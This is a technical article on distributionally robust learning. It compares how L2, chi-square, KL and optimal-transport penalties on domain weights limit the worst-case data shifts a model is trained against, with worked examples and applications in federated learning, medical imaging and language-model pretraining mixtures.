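# Optimal-transport and L2 penalties in distributionally robust learning: which shifts in the training data each one limits

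## Training against the worst plausible data distribution

Distributionally robust learning is a family of methods for training a predictive model without knowing exactly what data it will be used on. Ordinary training fits the model to the distribution of the training data, whereas robust training fits it to the worst distribution in a chosen set. The model's loss under that worst distribution is therefore an upper limit on its loss under every other distribution in the set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) call this set the ambiguity set in their survey of the field, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

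The size and shape of the set of plausible data distributions determine which changes in the data the model can withstand. An L2 penalty restricts this set based on how much the weights on the data sources change. An optimal-transport penalty also accounts for how far the probability mass moves.

### How a good average hides a bad domain

Suppose the training data come from K known sources, or domains. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Optimization over Multiple Domains*, have in mind a cloud provider that runs one digit-recognition model for all its customers, some of whom send handwritten digits and others photographs of house numbers. Let f_k(W) be the domain loss, meaning the model's average error on domain k when its parameters are W. Average-loss training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation, pools all the examples and so minimises

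(m_1/m) f_1(W) + … + (m_K/m) f_K(W),

where m_k is the number of examples from domain k and m is the total.

If the training data contain nine handwritten digits for every house number, a model with a loss of 0.1 on handwriting and 0.9 on house numbers has an average loss of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A second model, with losses of 0.25 and 0.30, averages 0.255. Minimizing the average loss selects the first model, although its loss on house numbers is three times as high.

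Real models show gaps of this kind. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019) pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, so that waterbirds mostly appeared against water and landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network trained on the average loss classified 97.3% of test images correctly overall, but 60.0% in its worst group.

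The pooled weights are also somewhat accidental. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) points out that in medical records they reflect how often doctors happened to order each combination of tests. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, raise the problem for federated learning, where a central model learns from data that stay on users' phones, and a phone's contribution may depend on whether it is charging or online. Their small proof shows that even infinitely many examples would not solve the problem. Two domains share a single input, whose label is always 1 in the first domain and equally likely to be 0 or 1 in the second. Training on the evenly weighted average makes the model give label 1 a probability of 3/4, which results in a cross-entropy loss of about 0.84 on the second domain. A probability of 1/2 would give a loss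 of about 0.69 on both.

### The adversary and the Group DRO objective

The robust alternative hands the weights to an adversary, the maximising player in a two-player game. The adversary picks domain weights p, which are K non-negative numbers summing to one, and training solves

min over W, max over p, of p·f(W), where p·f(W) = p_1 f_1(W) + … + p_K f_K(W).

This is the objective of Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation). Mohri and colleagues call the inner maximum the agnostic loss, and they also consider restricting the adversary to a smaller set of mixtures.

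Moving weight from a domain with a lower loss to one with a higher loss always raises p·f. With no other limit, the adversary therefore puts all the weight on the worst domain, making p one-hot, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Training then minimises the largest domain loss. In the digit example, this loss is 0.9 for the first model and 0.30 for the second, so the second is now the better choice.

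The one-hot solution makes the method sensitive to small changes in loss and to outliers. If the two losses are 0.50 and 0.51, the second domain gets all the weight, but a small fluctuation in the estimates can shift all of it to the first. A domain full of wrong labels, which no model can fit, would dominate training indefinitely. Qian and colleagues treat this sensitivity to outliers as a critical problem of the minimax formulation. It also matters for current practice because Group DRO is used well beyond image classifiers. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists DoReMi as one such use. DoReMi runs Group DRO on a small model to choose the mix of pre-training data for a language model.

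There is a further catch, which no limit on the adversary repairs. A large network may fit every training example, and then all the domain losses are near zero and the choice of p hardly matters. On a set of celebrity faces, Sagawa and colleagues found the same worst-group test accuracy, 41.1%, for average-loss training and for Group DRO. The two separated once something kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly: a strong L2 penalty on its parameters gave 37.8% and 86.7%, and stopping training early gave 25.0% and 88.3%. (This L2 penalty acts on W. The L2 penalty on domain weights is a different thing with the same name.)

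### Limiting the adversary by a radius or by a multiplier

To hold the adversary back, one chooses prior weights q and a distance D(p, q). The prior may be uniform, or it may reflect what the operator knows about the importance of each domain. A radius τ is a hard bound: the adversary may use any p with D(p, q) ≤ τ, and those p make up the ambiguity set. A multiplier λ is a price per unit of distance, and gives the penalised problem

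min over W, max over p, of p·f(W) − λ D(p, q).

Qian and colleagues write the penalty weight as λ/2, which only rescales λ. At λ = 0 this is plain Group DRO. As λ goes to infinity, p approaches q. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), which applies such a penalty to lung scans from several centres, treats this limit as average-loss training. With a uniform q, the two are exactly the same only if the domains have equal numbers of examples.

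For a fixed model, penalising D(p, q) and capping it at a radius produce the same worst cases. Let p* maximise the penalised expression, and set τ = D(p*, q). Any other p within radius τ has a penalty no larger than that of p*, so if its loss were higher, its penalised value would be higher too. No p can exceed the maximum, so p* is also the worst case within the radius. Conversely, if D is convex in p, Lagrange duality gives a matching multiplier for every positive τ, namely the λ that minimises λτ + max over p of [p·f − λ D(p, q)]. *Robust Utility Maximization with Intractable Claims under Distributional Ambiguity* (2025) notes for a related problem that the radius can be computed from the solution for a given multiplier, but the multiplier for a given radius generally has no explicit formula.

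The λ that matches a given radius depends on the losses, which change during training. If every domain loss is multiplied by a positive constant c, the penalised expression becomes c times [p·f − (λ/c) D(p, q)], so doubling the losses has the same effect on p as halving λ. Under a radius constraint, multiplying the losses by c doesn't change the adversary's choice of p.

For example, suppose two domains have equal prior weights and their losses differ by g. Let D be the squared L2 distance, which is the sum of the squared changes in weight. If the adversary shifts an amount s of weight from the domain with the lower loss to the other, the expected loss rises by sg and D is 2s². With a multiplier λ on D, the adversary's best shift is s = g/(4λ), up to a maximum of one half. With a radius τ that limits D, the best shift is s = √(τ/2), regardless of g.

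| Gap g between the domain losses | Weight on the worse domain, λ = 1 | Weight on the worse domain, τ = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1.6 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 2.0 or more | 1.00 | 0.70 |

In the table, the settings agree only at a gap of 0.8, the gap of the first digit model. When the gap doubles from 0.8 to 1.6, the extra loss from the adversary's move doubles from 0.16 to 0.32 under the radius, but quadruples from 0.16 to 0.64 under the multiplier. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2025) proves the proportional scaling for radius constraints in general, showing that the extra worst-case loss is a measure of the spread of the losses, of the same type as a standard deviation.

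So a fixed multiplier restrains the adversary least when one domain is doing very badly. This is useful if the domain is hard but learnable, since the weights move back towards q as the model improves, but harmful if the domain is corrupt. A radius also gives a clearer guarantee. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, observe that the solution under a radius is optimal for the worst case over a known set, and that such a guarantee is hard to get from a multiplier fixed in advance. The multiplier is popular largely because it is easier to compute with, which is why Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) gave up a prescribed radius in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*.

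The same two formulations appear in Hansen and Sargent's economics work on decision-makers who distrust their own models. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) states that the two are observationally equivalent but rank the alternatives differently.

### Optimal-transport distance

The squared L2 distance compares two sets of weights entry by entry. Optimal transport measures the least movement needed to turn one set into the other, counting both how much weight moves and how far.

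Two sites hold half a tonne of earth each, and the target is 0.3 tonnes on the first and 0.7 on the second. The ground cost is a number assigned to moving one tonne from one place to another. Here it is 1 between the sites and 0 for earth that stays put. A coupling is a plan that specifies how much earth goes from each starting place to each destination, using exactly what was there and delivering exactly what the target requires. If a tonnes stay on the first site, then 0.5 − a must leave it and 0.3 − a must arrive from the second, so the total cost is 0.8 − 2a. The plan with a = 0 sends earth in both directions, for a total cost of 0.8. The best plan leaves 0.3 tonnes on the first site and moves only 0.2, for a total cost of 0.2.

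The optimal-transport (OT) distance is this smallest total. For K domains and a matrix M of ground costs, it is

OT(p, q) = min over couplings P of the sum over i and j of P_ij M_ij.

A Wasserstein distance is an optimal-transport distance whose ground cost is a metric or a power of one. It is usually defined as the r-th root of the minimum total cost when the ground cost is the metric raised to the power r. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (Chen, Shi and Soh, 2026) also uses this definition. The term is used loosely, and Sinha and colleagues apply it to a much wider class of costs.

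If the second site is ten times as far away and the transport cost rises in proportion, the OT distance between the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.7) rises from 0.2 to 2, while their squared L2 distance stays at 0.08. With only two domains, this has the same effect as changing λ. With three or more, the adversary can choose whether to move weight to near or far domains, and the two distances can rank the same shifts differently.

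### Transport between domains and transport between data points

OT can move mass between domains or between individual data points. If it is applied to the K domain weights, M holds the K × K costs between domains, and the adversary can only reweight data that already exist. If it is applied to the data points, the cost measures how different two inputs are, such as two images, and the adversary can alter an example into one that appears nowhere in the training set. Sinha and colleagues contrast the data-point version with f-divergences, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depend only on probability ratios and are effective when the set of possible data points is fixed.

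The digit recogniser's training data is 90% handwriting and 10% house numbers. After deployment, the mix might become half and half while the images look as before, or the mix might stay the same while every house-number photograph is slightly blurred. Changing the domain weights can reproduce the new mix exactly. It cannot reproduce the blur, even with a larger radius on the weights, because a mixture of sharp photographs contains no blurred ones.

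Optimal transport gives the opposite result. Suppose the ground cost is a metric on images, with a distance of 1 between an image and its blurred version, and the minimum transport cost from the handwritten images to the house-number images is 20 per unit of mass. The blur affects a tenth of the data, so its transport cost is at most 0.1. The new mix requires moving 0.4 of the mass, for a transport cost of 0.4 × 20 = 8. A radius of 0.5 therefore covers the blur and excludes the new mix. A radius of 8 would cover both, but it would also include many distributions that nobody expects to meet.

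Readers can learn little from the phrase "robust in the Wasserstein sense" unless they know what the mass is and where it moves. Jian and Yang (2026) note that Group DRO keeps the distribution within each group fixed. Their method for training language models on human preferences, *TPO*, applies Wasserstein distances both across groups and within them.

### Origins

Kuhn and colleagues trace distributionally robust optimisation to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. For decades, ambiguity sets mostly specified such moments. Operations researchers later turned to neighbourhoods of the observed data, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) became a standard reference for Wasserstein balls around a sample. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization*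 (2019) also covers work on such balls by Pflug and Pichler and by Wozabal. Meanwhile, machine-learning researchers developed methods that train against the worst-case mixture of known sources, including agnostic federated learning and the Group DRO of Sagawa and colleagues, both from 2019. At the AAAI conference that year, Qian and colleagues connected the two lines of work by placing an L2 penalty and an OT penalty on the same domain weights. They tested both on pet photographs from two collections.

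## What an L2 penalty on domain weights constrains

An L2 penalty on the domain weights makes it costly for a model to do much worse on some domains than on others. This follows from solving the adversary's problem exactly. In the form that Qian and colleagues use, the adversary picks the weights p that maximise

p·f − (λ/2)‖p − q‖²,

where ‖p − q‖² is the squared L2 distance. Because of the factor of one half, λ = 2 in this form restrains the adversary as much as λ = 1 did in the earlier table.

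### The worst-case weights

Completing the square turns the adversary's objective into

−(λ/2)‖p − (q + f/λ)‖² + q·f + ‖f‖²/(2λ).

Only the first term contains p, so the adversary wants p to be as close as possible to q + f/λ, which is the prior weights plus each domain's loss divided by λ. That point is not normally a valid set of weights, because the losses push its sum above one. The best valid choice is its projection onto the simplex, meaning the nearest set of non-negative weights that sum to one. The projection subtracts the same number θ from every entry and replaces negative results with zero:

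p_k = max(0, q_k + f_k/λ − θ),

with θ chosen so that the weights sum to one.

Suppose that no weight reaches zero. Summing over the domains gives 1 = 1 + K f̄/λ − Kθ, where f̄ is the plain average of the K domain losses. Hence θ = f̄/λ, and

p_k = q_k + (f_k − f̄)/λ.

Each domain gains or loses weight in proportion to how far its loss is above or below the average loss f̄. The size of the change doesn't depend on the domain's prior weight, and f̄ is an unweighted average even when the prior weights q are unequal.

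The formula holds as long as λ is at least (f̄ − f_k)/q_k for every domain with a below-average loss. With a uniform prior, λ must be at least K times the gap between the average loss and the lowest one. For smaller λ, the projection removes the easiest domains, divides their prior weight equally among the rest, and recomputes the average loss over the remaining domains. With a uniform prior, all the weight goes to one domain only if its loss exceeds every other by λ or more, whereas plain Group DRO puts all the weight on the domain with the highest loss, however small the gap.

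### Mean loss plus spread

Putting the worst-case weights back into the objective shows what the model has to minimise. Write S for the sum of the squared deviations, (f_1 − f̄)² + … + (f_K − f̄)². The adversary's move raises the expected loss by S/λ and incurs a penalty of S/(2λ), so the value is

q·f + S/(2λ).

Training therefore minimises the model's average loss under the prior weights plus a term that grows with the spread of the losses across domains. A smaller λ makes this term larger.

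A radius has a similar effect. Let the adversary use any p with ‖p − q‖ ≤ τ, so that τ bounds the distance itself and not its square, as it did in the earlier table. The entries of p − q sum to zero, so subtracting f̄ from every loss leaves (p − q)·f unchanged. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

(p − q)·f ≤ ‖p − q‖ √S ≤ τ√S.

The adversary reaches this limit by changing the weights in proportion to f_k − f̄, provided none of them becomes negative. The worst-case loss is then q·f + τ√S. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves this result for a uniform prior and gives the exact condition for equality. If some weights reach zero, both formulas overstate the worst case but remain upper bounds.

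With two domains and a uniform prior, the worst-case weights satisfy f_1 − f_2 = λ(p_1 − p_2). With a smaller λ, the two losses must therefore be closer together unless the difference in weights grows to compensate. On their two collections of pet photographs, Qian and colleagues observed that the gap between the losses shrank as they lowered λ.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) describes a related method, V-REx, which adds the variance of the domain losses directly to the training objective instead of using an adversary. With a uniform prior, the L2 penalty gives an objective of the same form, up to a constant, as long as all the adversary's weights stay positive.

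The L2 penalty and V-REx differ once a weight would fall below zero. The derivative of the L2 worst-case value with respect to a domain loss f_k is the weight p_k. Since p_k cannot be negative, making the model worse on an easy domain never improves the L2 objective. V-REx has no such constraint, so a large enough multiplier in effect gives the easiest domain a negative weight, and training raises the loss on that domain. Krueger and colleagues accept this in order to push the losses towards equality. They also acknowledge that if some domains are inherently noisier than others, V-REx can make the predictions equally bad everywhere.

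The L2 adversary avoids that extreme, but when one domain is noisy, training can't remove all of the spread S, and it keeps lowering accuracy on the other domains to reduce the rest.

### What the L2 distance leaves out

The L2 distance does not depend on how similar the domains are, so moving 0.1 of the weight from handwritten digits to printed digits has the same penalty as moving 0.1 to car plates instead.

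The L2 penalty depends on how the operator divides the data into domains. Suppose the adversary adds weight s to one domain, which contributes s² to the squared distance. If the operator had split that domain at random into two equal halves, the adversary could produce the same shift by adding s/2 to each half, which would contribute only s²/2. An operator who records one hospital's scans under two names therefore makes it easier for the adversary to emphasise that hospital.

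The adversary's calculation uses only the average loss from each domain. Two domains may both have a loss of 0.3, one because the model is slightly unsure about every image and the other because it badly misreads one kind of image. The adversary treats these domains identically and cannot single out the misread images. Qian and colleagues consider this an advantage because an adversary that can reweight individual examples may mislead the model. Their argument is reasonable when labels are unreliable, but it is less reassuring if the group at risk is a minority that nobody has labelled separately within its domain.

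The adversary is also confined to mixtures of the K domains. Within these mixtures, the method doesn't need to assume a particular kind of change. If the domains differ both in their inputs and in how the labels depend on the inputs, reweighting covers both differences. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) explicitly assumes that the true distribution is a mixture of the clients' distributions, with unknown weights that may differ from the clients' shares of the samples.

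An experiment by Krueger and colleagues shows what can happen when this assumption fails. The task was to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with each digit coloured red or green. Green digits belonged to the 5–9 group 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain. Any mixture of the training domains keeps that figure between 80% and 90%. Average-loss training had a test accuracy of 17.1% and Group DRO 22.3%, both far worse than guessing, because the models had learned to rely on colour. An L2 penalty on non-negative weights only interpolates between these two methods.

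V-REx reached 68.7%, so penalising the spread without the non-negativity limit can help outside the mixtures. But that advantage appears fragile. On a benchmark suite where researchers selected models using only validation data from the training domains, V-REx scored 52.1% on coloured digits and average-loss training scored 52.0%.

### A bound on total variation

The L2 distance does limit how far the data distribution as a whole can change, even though it leaves out so much. The total variation between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to the same event. If P_k is the distribution of the data in domain k, changing the weights from q to p changes the probability of an event A by the sum over k of (p_k − q_k) P_k(A).

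This sum is greatest if A is certain in every domain that gained weight and impossible in every domain that lost it. The change then equals the total weight gained, which is half the sum of |p_k − q_k|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the full sum of |p_k − q_k| is at most √K ‖p − q‖. The total variation between the two mixtures is therefore at most

½ (|p_1 − q_1| + … + |p_K − q_K|) ≤ (√K/2) ‖p − q‖.

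The bound applies to error rates because misclassifying an example is one such event. With four domains and a radius of 0.1, the error rate on any allowed mixture is at most 10 percentage points above the error rate under the prior weights. This holds for every model, even if nobody has measured its loss on each domain.

The guarantee weakens as the number of domains grows. With 100 domains, the same radius allows a change of up to 50 percentage points. The bound is also loose when domains overlap. Moving weight between two identical domains, for example, doesn't change the data distribution. Total variation measures only how much probability moves, so a change from sharp images to slightly blurred ones may have the same total variation as a change from digits to car plates.

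### Comparison with chi-square and KL

Many robust methods penalise the weights with an f-divergence, most often chi-square or Kullback–Leibler (KL). The chi-square divergence divides each squared change by the prior weight:

χ²(p, q) = (p_1 − q_1)²/q_1 + … + (p_K − q_K)²/q_K.

With a uniform prior, every q_k is 1/K, so chi-square is K times the squared L2 distance, and the two penalties differ only in the scale of λ. Definitions of chi-square vary by a constant factor, and Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) include a factor of one half in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They apply the divergence to individual examples as well as to general distributions.

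The L2 and chi-square penalties differ when the prior is not uniform. Suppose one domain's weight rises from a prior of 0.01 to 0.11, and another's from 0.50 to 0.60. Each change adds 0.01 to the squared L2 distance, but the first adds 1 to chi-square and the second adds 0.02. The KL divergence, the sum of p_k log(p_k/q_k), also depends on the ratio of each weight to its prior.

The table gives the adversary's solution under each penalty. The L2 and chi-square formulas assume that no weight falls below zero.

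| Penalty | Worst-case weight on domain k | Extra loss above q·f | A domain with zero prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (λ/2)‖p − q‖² | q_k + (f_k − f̄)/λ | S/(2λ) | Can gain weight |
| (λ/2) χ²(p, q) | q_k + q_k (f_k − q·f)/λ | Variance of the losses under q, divided by 2λ | Stays at zero |
| λ KL(p, q) | Proportional to q_k exp(f_k/λ) | Close to the chi-square value when the losses differ by much less than λ | Stays at zero |

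When losses differ only slightly across domains, all three penalties yield an objective that increases with the spread of those losses. L2 counts each domain's deviation equally, while chi-square and KL weight it by the domain's prior. Weighting by the prior is useful when a domain's prior is small because it has few examples, since its measured loss is then unreliable. L2 is the better choice when the prior is small because the operator has neglected a group that needs protection, since chi-square and KL would give that group's loss too little weight.

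Chi-square and KL also avoid the problem with split domains. If the operator splits a domain into two halves, each with half the prior weight, then adding s to the domain's total weight, divided evenly between the halves, contributes 2 × (s/2)²/(q_k/2) to the chi-square divergence. This equals s²/q_k, the same as before the split.

An L2 penalty has a clear advantage when a domain's prior weight is zero. A cloud provider might set its prior from current traffic and so assign zero to a customer who has not started yet. Under KL, giving that customer any weight makes the penalty infinite, and chi-square has the same defect because it divides by the prior weight. Qian and colleagues mention this weakness of KL as a reason for the recent interest in optimal transport. Under L2, the new customer gains weight once its loss is high enough, so KL's weakness is not a reason to prefer optimal transport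 to L2.

Chi-square and KL divergences give similar bounds on total variation. The chi-square bound is ½√χ², which equals the L2 bound when the prior is uniform. The KL bound is √(KL/2), by Pinsker's inequality. Neither formula explicitly contains the number of domains, so adding domains changes the total-variation bound implied by a fixed L2 radius but not the one implied by a fixed chi-square or KL radius.

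### Penalised weights in federated learning and medical imaging

Recent methods for reweighting domains rarely use an explicit L2 penalty like that of Qian and colleagues. Most use KL, some cap the weights, and others have no penalty.

In federated learning, each client acts as a domain. *Communication-Efficient Federated Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo and Yang, 2024) gives two versions of Group DRO for this setting. One penalizes the KL divergence of the client weights from uniform. Its inner maximum has a closed form, λ log of the average of exp(f_k/λ), so the server doesn't need to store or update a vector of weights. Each client's gradient is weighted in proportion to exp(f_k/λ), and the clients share an estimate of the average of these exponentials.

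The other version caps every weight at 1/n, which makes the objective the average loss of the n worst clients. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, recommend such a cap to keep a few outlier groups from dominating training. Guo and Yang, by contrast, warn that the capped version can be sensitive to outliers and malicious clients, and suggest KL where that is a concern.

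The cap gives a weight of 1/n to each of the n clients with the highest losses and none to the others, so a small error in a loss near the threshold can change which clients are included. But a single corrupt client never gets more than 1/n, however high its loss. Under a KL penalty, its weight grows exponentially with its loss and can approach one. An L2 penalty gives it all the weight once its loss is far enough above the others. The cap is therefore the safest of the three against one badly corrupted client.

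Not all recent federated methods penalize the weights. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Multi-Source Data* (2026) lets them take any value in the simplex and limits only the changes within each client.

In medical imaging, *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* adds a KL term with a multiplier α to Group DRO. For COVID-19 detection in scans from four centres, the average F1 score rose from 0.817 at α = 0 to 0.835 at α = 0.5. The second task was to classify lung disease in men and women, and one group, women with squamous cell carcinoma, had only five training scans. The scores on this task were 0.804 at α = 0, 0.759 at 0.1, 0.787 at 0.3, 0.815 at 0.5 and 0.787 at 1.

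These results are weak evidence for the penalty. The second validation set had only 155 scans, and the printed equations leave α out of the update of the group weights. The KL term appears only in the loss that trains the network, where the weights are constants, so it has no gradient. Under these equations, α cannot change the trained model, and the differences between the runs would be noise. A working KL penalty has to enter the weight update and pull the weights back towards uniform at each step, which the released code may do even though the printed equations don't.

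### Domain weights in language-model pretraining

Language-model developers use domain weights to decide how much web text, code or scientific writing goes into the training data. The best-known robust method for choosing these weights is *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023). *DoReMi* first trains a small reference model on an initial mixture. It then trains a second small model with Group DRO, using each domain's excess loss over the reference model as that domain's loss. It averages the domain weights over this second run and uses the averages to sample the data for a much larger model.

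The excess loss corrects for inherently noisy domains. If a text source is hard for any model to predict, the reference model's loss on it is also high, and subtracting that loss removes most of the difference from other domains. The same correction would work under an L2 penalty if f_k were replaced by the excess loss.

DoReMi does not penalise distance from a prior. Its adversary may use any weights, and the initial mixture affects only the reference model. The procedure steadies the weights through gradual exponential updates, mixing in 0.1% of the uniform distribution at each step, and averaging at the end. The final weights can still be far from the starting mixture. On the Pile, which has 22 text sources, the weight on general web pages (Pile-CC) rose from 0.11 to 0.61, while the weight on arXiv papers fell from 0.105 to 0.004. In all, 58% of the weight moved between domains. The L2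 distance between the old and new weights is about 0.53, which gives an upper bound of 1.25 on total variation. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the L2 bound is useless for a shift of this size over this many domains.

The large shift improved results in this experiment. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mixture improved on every domain, including those whose weights had been reduced, and matched the baseline's accuracy on downstream tasks in 2.6 times fewer steps. The weights were less stable, since a different web source received the largest increase when a 1-billion-parameter model replaced the 280-million-parameter one.

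*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports that DoReMi's weights oscillate strongly during training and need a great deal of data to settle. The paper's successor method, ByDoRe, learns a probability distribution over possible mixtures and penalises its KL divergence from a uniform prior. This divergence compares distributions over whole mixtures, so it differs from a KL penalty on the weights. ByDoRe looks for mixtures that give a low loss on validation data and has no adversary, so it offers no worst-case guarantee.

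In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) return to penalizing the domain weights. Their theory covers a model with a single neuron and allows either a KL or a chi-square penalty for moving away from uniform weights. The chi-square version is the L2 penalty with a rescaled λ. For their language-model experiment, they chose KL. They continued the pretraining of Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B and replaced only the rule that updates the domain weights.

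After 92.4 million tokens, the average accuracy over 11 tasks was 49.87% with the new rule and 48.91% with the DoReMi-style one. Cao and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. About two-thirds of the gain comes from one question-answering task, BoolQ, and accuracy fell slightly on four others. The new rule also extrapolates from recent changes in the weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the KL penalty.

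## What an optimal-transport penalty on domain weights constrains

An optimal-transport penalty increases with the distance the adversary moves weight between domains. If two domains are far enough apart, the adversary gains nothing by moving weight from one to the other, even if the gap between their losses is large.

Let M_ij be the ground cost of moving one unit of weight from domain i to domain j, with M_ii = 0 and no negative entries. The adversary starts from the prior weights q and maximises

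p·f − λ OT(p, q).

### The threshold rule

OT(p, q) is itself a minimum over couplings. With a minus sign in front, it becomes a maximum, so the adversary in effect chooses the coupling P directly. Let P_ij be the weight that goes from domain i to domain j. The weight arriving at j is p_j, so the expected loss p·f is the sum of P_ij f_j, and the adversary's whole objective is

the sum over i and j of P_ij (f_j − λM_ij).

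The only constraint left is that the weight leaving domain i, including any that stays put, adds up to q_i. The adversary can therefore treat each domain separately and send all its weight to the destination with the highest f_j − λM_ij. This gives

max over p of [p·f − λ OT(p, q)] = the sum over i of q_i max over j of (f_j − λM_ij).

Each unit of weight that stays on domain i contributes the loss f_i. Weight moves from i to domain j only if the loss gap f_j − f_i exceeds the transport penalty λM_ij. If any weight leaves i, all of it does, except when there are ties.

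The first digit model has a loss of 0.1 on handwriting and 0.9 on house numbers, and the ground cost between these domains is 20. We now add a third domain, printed digits, on which the model has a loss of 0.4. The ground cost from printed digits is 5 to handwriting and 15 to house numbers. The table gives f_j − λM_ij for each move from domain i to domain j, with λ = 0.05.

| Weight starts at | Ends at handwriting | Ends at printed digits | Ends at house numbers |
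|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| Printed digits | −0.15 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| House numbers | −0.90 | −0.35 | 0.90 |

The best entry in the first row moves the weight to printed digits, and the best entries in the other two rows leave the weight where it is. With a uniform prior, the worst-case weights are therefore 0 for the first domain, 2/3 for printed digits and 1/3 for house numbers. House numbers have by far the highest loss but gain no weight because they are too far from the other two domains.

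*A Smoothed Dual Approach for Variational Wasserstein Problems* (Cuturi and Peyré, 2015) describes this solution as a nearest-neighbour assignment and credits it to Carlier and colleagues. The paper's expression for the maximum omits the transport cost. In the digit example, it would give 0.567, the expected loss p·f, whereas the true maximum is 0.483.

The rule also makes the weights jump. In the example, no weight moves when λ is above 0.06. Between 1/30 and 0.06, handwriting's share goes to printed digits. Below 1/30, all the weight goes to house numbers, so two-thirds of the total moves as λ crosses that value. A small fluctuation in a measured loss can also cause a jump. Plain optimal transport therefore keeps some of Group DRO's instability, although a jump requires the loss gap to cross a threshold set by distance. Under an L2 penalty, the weights change continuously.

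A hard radius removes the all-or-nothing behaviour for at least some of the weight. The adversary makes the moves that raise the loss most per unit of transport cost, and stops partway through a move when it reaches the radius. With a radius of 1 in the digit example, it moves 0.2 of the weight from handwriting to printed digits, for a transport cost of 0.2 × 5 = 1, and raises the expected loss by 0.06.

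### Steep differences in loss

The L2 penalty turned training into minimising the mean loss plus a measure of its spread. The optimal-transport penalty leads to a different objective. It replaces each domain's loss f_i by

max over j of (f_j − λM_ij),

and training minimises the average of these raised losses under the prior weights. If M is a metric, the raised losses are the smallest ones that are at least as high as the originals and differ between any two domains by no more than λ times their distance. In the digit example, the losses 0.10, 0.40 and 0.90 become 0.15, 0.40 and 0.90.

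The adversary therefore shifts weight only where the loss rises steeply between neighbouring domains. If the loss climbs gradually enough from easy domains to hard ones, the weights stay unchanged even when the total difference in loss is very large. Whether this is desirable depends on why the distant domain is hard. If it contains corrupt data, the threshold protects the other domains from it up to a point. If it represents a legitimate group of users, that group keeps its prior weight and the model continues to do badly on it.

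The metric assumption also rules out chains, in which weight moves from domain i to domain j while j's own weight moves to a third domain k. If moving weight from j to k were worth the penalty, then by the triangle inequality, moving i's weight directly to k would be better than moving it to j. Squared distances violate the triangle inequality and allow such chains. For example, handwriting's weight could move to printed digits while the weight already on printed digits moves to house numbers.

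An optimal-transport penalty handles split domains better than an L2 penalty does. If an operator records one hospital's scans under two names, with zero transport cost between them and the same transport costs to all other hospitals, the adversary's maximum does not change as long as both halves have the same loss. In practice, the measured losses will differ slightly. The adversary then puts all of the hospital's weight on the half with the higher loss, since moving weight between the halves has zero transport cost.

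### Equal costs and total variation

Suppose every move between different domains costs 1. The cheapest plan leaves as much weight in place as it can, which is min(p_k, q_k) on domain k, and moves the rest for a cost of 1 per unit. Hence

OT(p, q) = ½ (|p_1 − q_1| + … + |p_K − q_K|).

If every two distinct domains are distance 1 apart, the optimal-transport cost is the total variation between the two sets of weights, or half their L1 distance. The penalty then ignores how similar the domains are. The worst-case reweighting moves all the weight from any domain whose loss is more than λ below the highest to the domain with the highest loss. Total variation still has one advantage over L2, because its radius directly bounds the change in the error rate, regardless of the number of domains.

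Equal transport costs may be appropriate for some groups. *Distributionally-Robust Optimization with Noisy Data for Discrete Uncertainties Using Total Variation Distance* (2023) notes that distances between categories such as male and female can be artificial, and uses total variation partly for that reason. Total variation also yields a linear programme for the worst case.

With only two domains and a symmetric cost, optimal transport reduces to total variation multiplied by that cost. Qian and colleagues ran their optimal-transport penalty only on the two collections of pet photographs, so their experiment could not test whether accounting for distance helps.

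### A bound on the change in the data

The ground costs have a concrete meaning if M_ij is the Wasserstein distance between the data in domain i and the data in domain j. In that case, OT(p, q) is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between the two mixtures of data. (Here the distance is the first-order kind, with the metric itself as ground cost.)

The proof combines the optimal coupling P of the domain weights with optimal plans for moving data between domains. For each pair of domains, it takes the optimal plan from the data distribution of domain i, P_i, to that of domain j, and gives this plan the weight P_ij. The weighted sum of these plans moves the mixture with weights q to the mixture with weights p, since the weight leaving domain i is q_i and the weight arriving at domain j is p_j. Its total cost is the sum of P_ij M_ij, which is OT(p, q), so the optimal transport cost between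 the two mixtures is at most OT(p, q).

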